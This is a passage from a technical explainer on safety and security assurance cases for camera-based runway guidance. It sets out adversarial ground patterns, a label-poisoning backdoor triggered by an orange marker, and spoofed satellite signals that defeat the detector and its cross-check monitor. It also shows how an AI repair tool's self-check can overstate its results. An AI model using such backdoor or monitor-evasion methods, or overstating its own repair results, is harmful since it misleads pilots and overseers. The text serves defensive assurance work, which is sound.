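**Threat scenario 1: an altered scene.** An attacker lays pale sheets on the grass beside the runway in a pattern that makes the system detect the runway 40 m to the right of its true position. It is uncertain whether the security standards cover this. According to GlobalSpec's summary, DO-356, the American standard on methods, does not address airport security or physical attacks on the aircraft or ground elements. The maker and the authority agree to include the scenario anyway, because the effect on the pilot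 is the same whichever document covers it.

An independent team with a copy of the network designs patterns to defeat both the detector and the cross-check. In 300 simulated approaches, the patterns mislead the detector 120 times, and the cross-check removes the guidance each time. Since no attempt defeats both, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is about 1%, for attackers no better than the team. The design argument is stronger than this figure because the 20 m limit holds for any pattern. The trials mainly test whether the maker has implemented the cross-check correctly. Flights over printed sheets at a closed airfield test whether the simulation was realistic.

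The attacker can still make the guidance disappear at will, which is a minor condition. An attacker who also sends false satellite signals that match the pattern could mislead the pilot. The maker rates this combination as difficult but not impossible, and bans the function in areas with known satellite interference. It takes only modest credit for the pilot's view of the runway.

In threat scenario 2, an employee of a labelling company poisons the training images by changing 250 of 100,000 labels, so that the network places the runway 40 m from its true position whenever an orange marker stands beside it. The maker keeps a record of where every image came from and recalculates the labels of its synthetic images. Two companies label each photograph separately, and the maker examines any difference of more than two pixels between their labels.

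To test these checks, the independent team plants 20 different sets of altered labels without telling the reviewers, who find 19. At 95% confidence, the reviewers could still miss up to 22% of such sets, so the checks are not enough on their own. The cross-check limits the effect of any remaining hidden trigger because it works the same way whatever caused the detector's error. Two risks remain: one trigger could remove the guidance on every aircraft of the type, and the trigger combined with false satellite signals could mislead a pilot.

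The assurance case brings this together.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The guidance is acceptably safe and secure for daylight approaches | Claims 2 to 6 cover ordinary errors, both threat scenarios and loss of guidance | Safety and security assessments with independent review | No serious threat scenario is missing |
| 2. Ordinary errors mislead the pilot less than once in 100,000 flight hours | The detector errs on at most 1 approach in 10,000, and the cross-check stops at least 90% of these errors | 30,000 realistic approaches without a dangerous error; artificial errors fed to the cross-check | Flights last about an hour and resemble the tests |
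| 3. An altered scene cannot mislead the pilot by more than 20 m | The cross-check removes larger errors, whatever the pattern | 300 simulated attacks; flights over printed sheets | The satellite signal is genuine |
| 4. Poisoned images cannot mislead the pilot by more than 20 m | Label checks make a trigger less likely, and the cross-check limits its effect | Test with planted labels; records of origin | Suppliers report breaches; the satellite signal is genuine |
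| 5. The detector and the cross-check do not fail for the same reason | They use different sensors, programs and computers | Search for common causes; attacks designed against both | No update gives them a shared input |
| 6. The pilot can cope when the guidance disappears | The runway is in sight, and at least 32 seconds remain | Simulator sessions with crews who do not expect the loss | Crews use the function only in clear daylight |

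The test approaches support claim 2 but would not be enough for claim 1. Valentin and colleagues argue more generally that good results on unseen test data cannot be sufficient for an assurance case for vision-based landing, because testing cannot show that errors are absent.

Reviewers should spend most of their time looking for reasons to doubt the safety argument. Researchers call these reasons defeaters, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies them. One defeater here is that pilots may follow the display instead of looking outside, which would undermine the classification of misleading guidance as major. The simulator sessions should therefore also include cases where wrong guidance stays on the display.

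### When the detector and its monitor share a weakness

Claims 2, 3 and 4 all depend on claim 5. If the maker replaced the satellite cross-check with the geometric check that Valentin and colleagues developed, to save a sensor, claim 5 would be false. The geometric check works directly from the network's predictions, so it can miss a pattern or trigger that moves all four corners together.

If the monitor stops only 40% of ordinary errors instead of 90%, misleading guidance would occur on 6 in 100,000 approaches, six times the limit in claim 2. The 20 m limit in claims 3 and 4 would no longer hold. In the simulated attacks, the attacker would succeed in up to 40% of attempts instead of fewer than 1%. Claim 6 would remain true but would no longer help, because the guidance would stay on the display and the pilot would get no warning.

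A later update that seems reasonable can also introduce a shared weakness. Suppose an update saves computing time by searching for the runway only where the satellite position predicts it. An attacker sends false signals that shift this position by 150 m, towards a parallel taxiway. The search area then contains the taxiway, and the detector marks it as the runway. The position calculated from the camera image agrees with the false satellite position, so the cross-check leaves the guidance on the display, and the guidance directs the pilot to the taxiway. The update allows the attacker to succeed with one attack instead of two coordinated ones.

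The updated detector might do better in tests on ordinary images, since a smaller search area contains fewer things it could mistake for a runway. The maker would notice the problem only by checking the update against claim 5. It could then go back to searching the whole image, or add a source that does not depend on satellites, such as the runway's radio landing signals where they exist.

### How a new breach or vulnerability reopens the case

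An assurance case needs conditions, set in advance, for reopening it. For this function, the maker records how often the cross-check removes the guidance. If the normal rate is one approach in 1,000, six removals in 500 approaches to one airport are far more than chance would explain. The cause could be building work beside the runway, satellite interference or someone testing patterns, and the maker can suspend the function at that airport while it investigates.

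A newly published attack affects claim 3 first. Suppose researchers show how to design effective patterns without a copy of the network. The severity stays the same, but the level of threat rises because an attacker no longer has to steal anything. The independent team has to repeat the 300 simulated attacks with the new method. The 20 m limit still holds, so the aircraft can probably keep flying with the function on. If the maker had relied on the network being hard to obtain, it would have had to switch the function off.

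Claim 4 must be reassessed after a breach at the labelling company, even if no aircraft has shown a wrong runway. The maker can use the records of origin to identify the images that passed through the company during the break-in, have them labelled again and train a new network. The tests for claims 2 and 3 used the old network, so the maker must repeat them. It must also repeat the tests that support claim 5, which attack the detector and the cross-check together. Claim 6 needs no new evidence unless the new network makes the guidance disappear more often or in different conditions.

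If a vulnerability in the satellite receiver also lets an attacker reach the camera's computer, claim 5 has to be reassessed. Claims 3 and 4 are in doubt even if it doesn't, because both assume a genuine satellite signal. The maker and the authority may have to withdraw the function on the whole fleet until the vulnerability is repaired.

The maker also needs evidence that a repair has worked, and automated tools can overstate this. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, studied tools that use AI to find vulnerable code, repair it and check the result. Under their simplest assumptions, the true share of vulnerabilities repaired is

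share found × share of those repaired

Suppose a program contains 100 vulnerabilities, and the tool finds 80 and repairs 72 of them. Its final check, which also detects 80% of vulnerable code, flags six or seven of the eight failed repairs. The tool then appears to have repaired about 92% of what it found, although 28 of the original 100 vulnerabilities remain. Reporting the 92% in an assurance case would overstate what the repair achieved, so the maker should test the repaired system with a method independent of the tool.
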